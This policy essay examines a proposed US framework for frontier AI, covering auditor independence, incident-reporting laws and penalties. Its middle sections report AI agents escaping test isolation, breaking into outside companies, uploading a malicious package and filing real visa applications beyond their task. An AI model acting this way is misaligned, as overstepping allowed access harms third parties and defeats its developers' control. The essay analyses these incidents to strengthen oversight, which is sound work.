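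If developers choose their own auditors and any auditor's certificate lets a model go on sale, they have every reason to pick the faster, cheaper audit. An auditor that quotes $2 million and eight weeks would have to cut corners or lose the work to a rival that quotes $300,000 and ten days. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN warns of this in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), where he says a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both work for firms that sell assessments and could gain from accreditation rules that kept out new competitors. But the problem is real, and accountancy had it too. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

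Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But independence can be a matter of degree. The consultancy Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, formed a partnership with the company in 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a partner.

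In a September memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund the system through industry fees and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers could not choose their own. An auditor who failed a model would then have less reason to fear losing the developer's next contract. The fees would be opt-in, so the developers most in need of checking could stay out. To make audits compulsory, Cantwell would have to require every developer of a covered model to pay.

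The memo favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, and a president who wanted to help a friendly company could press it to assign a lenient auditor. Choosing at random among accredited auditors would make this harder.

Government could also conduct the audits itself. Khan suggests that with so few laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry starting from scratch. Congress could, however, give private auditors the same authority as government ones. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for independent auditors, either in government or accredited by it, with the power to prohibit the release of a dangerous system. CAISI is the obvious federal candidate, but in November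 it still had no permanent leader, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

For now, government would probably work better as a backstop to private auditors than as the only auditor. Its experts could test for weapons risks, repeat a sample of private audits to catch lenient auditors, and take over when no accredited auditor could start within, say, 30 days. CAISI would need more staff to do this, but not as many as it would need to audit every release.

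## Reporting serious failures and penalising violations

Cantwell's third principle addresses dangers that audits miss and failures that happen before an audit begins. Frontier developers would have to tell the public about their models' potential risks and what they do to reduce them, and report safety incidents. Developers that broke the rules would face consequences.

Roll Call lists "unsafe recursive self-improvement" among the framework's reportable incidents but gives no general test of what makes an incident serious, no reporting deadline and no recipient for the reports. It says that developers would disclose risks publicly, but not whether the incident reports would also be public. Cantwell may want the government to receive those reports in confidence, as it does under existing laws.

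### Public disclosure of risks

The FRONTIER Act is one example of how public disclosure could work. A developer releasing a new model would have to publish, by the time of release, the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The developer could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger the public, but it would have to justify the redactions, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the government a complete copy. If such a rule had applied to METR's November report on Anthropic, officials could have read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

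Deciding how much of the evidence should be public is harder. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". She notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. If a developer says only that it considers the risk of losing control low, outsiders have nothing to check. Other researchers could use the evidence to challenge that conclusion if the developer also published the number of test runs and described the ones in which the model misbehaved.

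Her argument is strongest for loss of control, where the methods are poor and more critics would help. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a full account of what a model got right could help someone make such a weapon.

### Which failures developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act are more specific about incidents than Cantwell is. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

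| | Cantwell's framework, as Roll Call reported it | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safety incidents, including unsafe recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic harm; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if someone is killed or injured; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely follows California's list | The same kinds of incident as in California, but loss of control and theft count even if nobody is hurt |
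| Deadline | Not given | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Not given | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent dangers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who sign up; law enforcement for imminent dangers |
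| Confidentiality | Not given | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary | Broadly similar, with yearly reports by the new office | Access only for staff who need it; anonymised yearly summary |
| Penalty | Civil or criminal, undecided | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

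The most important difference is the injury condition. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself to 1,000 rented computers, and engineers shut it down before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require a report because the developer lost control of the model. California's law probably would not, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither counts deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report every such test that worked.

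Some Republicans also want mandatory reports. U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to report serious safety failures, cybersecurity breaches and other high-risk incidents to the commerce secretary, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

Cantwell's example, unsafe recursive self-improvement, would be hard to define. Read literally, Roll Call's phrase "without human instruction" would exclude an agent that a researcher told to "make the next model better" and then left alone for two weeks. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

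A reporting rule would work better if it listed observable events instead of relying on a general definition. It might require a developer to report any training run that an agent started without permission, or any change an agent made to its successor's safeguards without a person's approval. The rule would then depend less on how people interpret "unsafe", and an engineer could recognise a reportable event without asking a lawyer.

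Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act lists self-improvement as an incident in its own right. But both would have large developers send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A gradual handover of research to AI might appear in these summaries even if nothing qualified as an incident.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company disclosed the attack late that month. By its account, it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

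Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic partly blamed the mistake, but it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

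Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Of the three sets of rules in the table, only California's was in force. State officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief. This was probably because nobody was hurt. The other three companies' incidents, as the companies described them, would probably have fallen below the threshold too. None of the incidents would probably have required a report under New York's law either, since its list is so close to California's. OpenAI did notify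 the European Union's authorities, GovAI adds, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of its models. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing five days after Hugging Face had contained it, so the report might have been due as late as eight days after containment. The deadline would have been earlier if OpenAI had noticed the damage to its own infrastructure sooner.

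Anthropic's case is less clear. Its models attacked targets they had been told to attack, but the company had lost track of where those targets were. A lawyer could call this a configuration mistake rather than a "loss of control", a phrase the bill's definitions do not explain. Anthropic's own finding that the models behaved recklessly suggests that the company should have to report. The same uncertainty could arise over Meta and Google. Congress could avoid the argument by adding a clearer trigger for reporting, such as a model entering a computer system without the system owner's permission. Under that rule, all four companies would have had to report within three days of finding out.

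Even that trigger would not cover a fifth episode. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, which Anthropic disclosed in October after notifying the government. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

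The public can fill in that form, so the model arguably did not break into anything, and there was almost no harm. But if someone had noticed and reported the May applications in May, there might have been none in August. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses like this, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

The White House's AI task force, which Hoefer calls the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents. This arrangement could start long before any statute. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary of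 commerce 180 days to set up a reporting system, so even if Congress had passed the bill on 22 July, the date of its text, the system might not have been ready until January 2027.

But a company that ignores the task force's demand does not break any reporting law. A military official may also be a poor choice to share lessons with private companies and foreign researchers, because much of what Michael's department handles is secret.

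### SB 53's first year

SB 53 had been in force for about ten months when the Carnegie Endowment published its study.

In that study, Ziosi and twelve colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. A government that acts too early may be stuck with a bad policy, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lets the state check what they say. The information should help legislators write better rules.

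The law's first year suggests that it is not collecting enough information about incidents. Ziosi's group writes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical before the law passed. It also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, decide how to sort it, and respond to possible recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack, probably the most widely discussed AI failure of the year, is the obvious example of the first problem because the state's mandatory rule did not cover it.

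The study is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, so it is weaker evidence on whether the law has made anyone safer. One of its writers also now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027. If it contains very few, readers will have to work out whether developers had few serious failures or the reporting threshold excluded most of them.

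California could lower that threshold by removing a few words about death and injury. Cantwell has not yet written a definition, so she can leave out similar wording from the start.

### Early warning and shared learning

The events of July to September are good evidence that one company's disclosure helps others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that soon after the attack on Hugging Face, developers identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic's first disclosure came about a week after OpenAI's. The companies already had much of the evidence in their records, and OpenAI's disclosure gave them a reason to look.

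That success complicates the case for mandatory reports, since no American law required OpenAI's public announcement. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so staying silent would have been risky. If a model had broken into a company with worse security, perhaps only its developer would have noticed. GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the AI firms themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

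A confidential report could also have been less useful than OpenAI's announcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would send Congress and the president anonymised totals once a year, starting no later than 1 January 2028. A developer with the same weakness in its test network needs to know sooner. The bill's section on incident reports also doesn't require a developer to tell the company whose systems its model entered. A better rule would require the developer to warn the victim at once and the government to send other developers a short technical alert within days, leaving out the company's name if necessary.

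Investigating an incident matters as much as reporting it quickly, because engineers write the first report before they know what happened, and it will often be wrong. GovAI wants independent investigations of the more serious cases, rules on which records developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure they fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by letting the under secretary order an extra outside assessment of a very large developer after an incident, and by letting developers amend their first reports.

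### Over-reporting and security details

The tens of thousands of incidents that Cantwell and Rounds cited in October suggest that a broad definition would be risky. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Axios' finding that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew, and notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review every incident report from a developer. If 20,000 arrived and each took an hour to review, the work would occupy 11 people for a year, and an important report could wait behind thousands of others.

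Two levels of reporting would avoid most of this. A developer would report within 72 hours if a model escaped its test environment, entered someone else's system, stole or copied weights, or interfered with the people monitoring it. It would list all other incidents in a quarterly table, with counts by category and a few examples. Officials could ask about a category that had suddenly tripled. Regulators would still have to trust the developer to sort the cases correctly, though an auditor could check a sample.

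The danger of exposing security details is real but easier to manage. Criminals could copy the method from an account of exactly how an agent escaped, or the account could end up in the training data of a later model. Software companies already handle a similar problem by fixing a flaw before they publish the details. The FRONTIER Act's limits on access to the reports would also help, although foreign spies will target any office that collects accounts of the country's worst AI failures.

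Developers will never learn of some failures. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Matias and Zhang cite this to argue for independent incident reporting. The developer of an open model usually doesn't know that someone is running it, so it can't report what happens. Hospitals, internet providers and security researchers sometimes can. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public file a report, but the under secretary would be free to ignore it.

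### Incentives not to look

A reporting duty that begins when a company learns of an incident gives careless companies an advantage. Suppose one developer records everything its agents do and finds 40 escapes in a year, while another keeps records for only a week and finds two. The first must file 40 reports and may get press coverage for them, while the second looks safer without having broken any reporting rule.

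Cantwell's framework could make this worse, because her standards would have to address agents that escape secure test environments. A developer that honestly reported an escape might then be providing evidence that it had violated the standard, and could be penalised for it.

Aviation has dealt with the same conflict for half a century. American pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Cantwell has already used aviation to argue against self-certification, and this reporting system would suit her third principle well.

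GovAI recommends testing a similar "safe harbor" to encourage early and candid reports from AI developers. It would be narrower than the protection from lawsuits that ARI opposes, because it could reduce only the government's penalty and leave injured people free to sue. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If an anonymous report described a huge model breaking into a well-known company, people would soon identify the developer.

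Protection for honest reports should come with a duty to look for failures. NIST could require developers to keep complete records of agents' actions for, say, a year and to search those records for signs that an agent has escaped. Auditors could plant a few harmless fake incidents and check whether the developer finds them. A developer that reported nothing all year would have to show that its monitoring worked.

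### Civil or criminal penalties

The Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that both civil and criminal penalties were possible, depending on the violation. Whether a penalty is civil or criminal affects who is penalised, what the government must prove and how freely engineers will talk.

In a civil case, the government usually has to show only that a violation was more likely than not, and a company that loses pays a fine. A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, usually proof that the defendant acted knowingly, but the court can send a convicted person to prison.

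Fines may be too small to change what a big developer does. For a company that takes in $10 billion a year, California's maximum of $1 million for a violation is less than an hour's revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act a "visibility bill at heart", but its daily fine is more serious, and hiding an incident for 90 days could cost up to $90 million. The company might still take the risk. If it expected to lose $50 million in business by disclosing, and thought it had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine would be only $18 million. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would deter more. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or $300 million for this company.

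The threat of prison affects executives personally because a company can't serve the sentence for them. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstruction and of concealing a felony after he hid a 2016 data breach from federal investigators. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. If Congress required incident reports, a manager who knowingly filed a false one could therefore face prosecution even if the new law provided only for fines.

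Criminal penalties would make engineers afraid to explain what went wrong. Engineers who might go to prison because an agent escaped on their shift would be wise to call a lawyer first, and they have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Investigators and other developers would then learn less from the incident. It would therefore make sense to reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly hide an incident, destroy records or falsify a report, and to use civil fines for late reports and careless security.

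Liability for harm is another possibility. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products and let the US attorney general sue over them. Such a law would help after someone had been hurt, but it would do little about a developer that kept quiet about an escape that hurt nobody.

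For the largest companies, a delayed launch may be a harsher penalty than a fine. If each day's delay to a new model costs $5 million in sales, an order delaying it for a month costs $150 million. Cantwell's audits would give the government a natural way to impose such delays, because an auditor could refuse to pass a model while its developer had an unreported incident outstanding. Congress would need to let the developer appeal quickly, since an official with a grudge could otherwise cite some incident to delay every launch.
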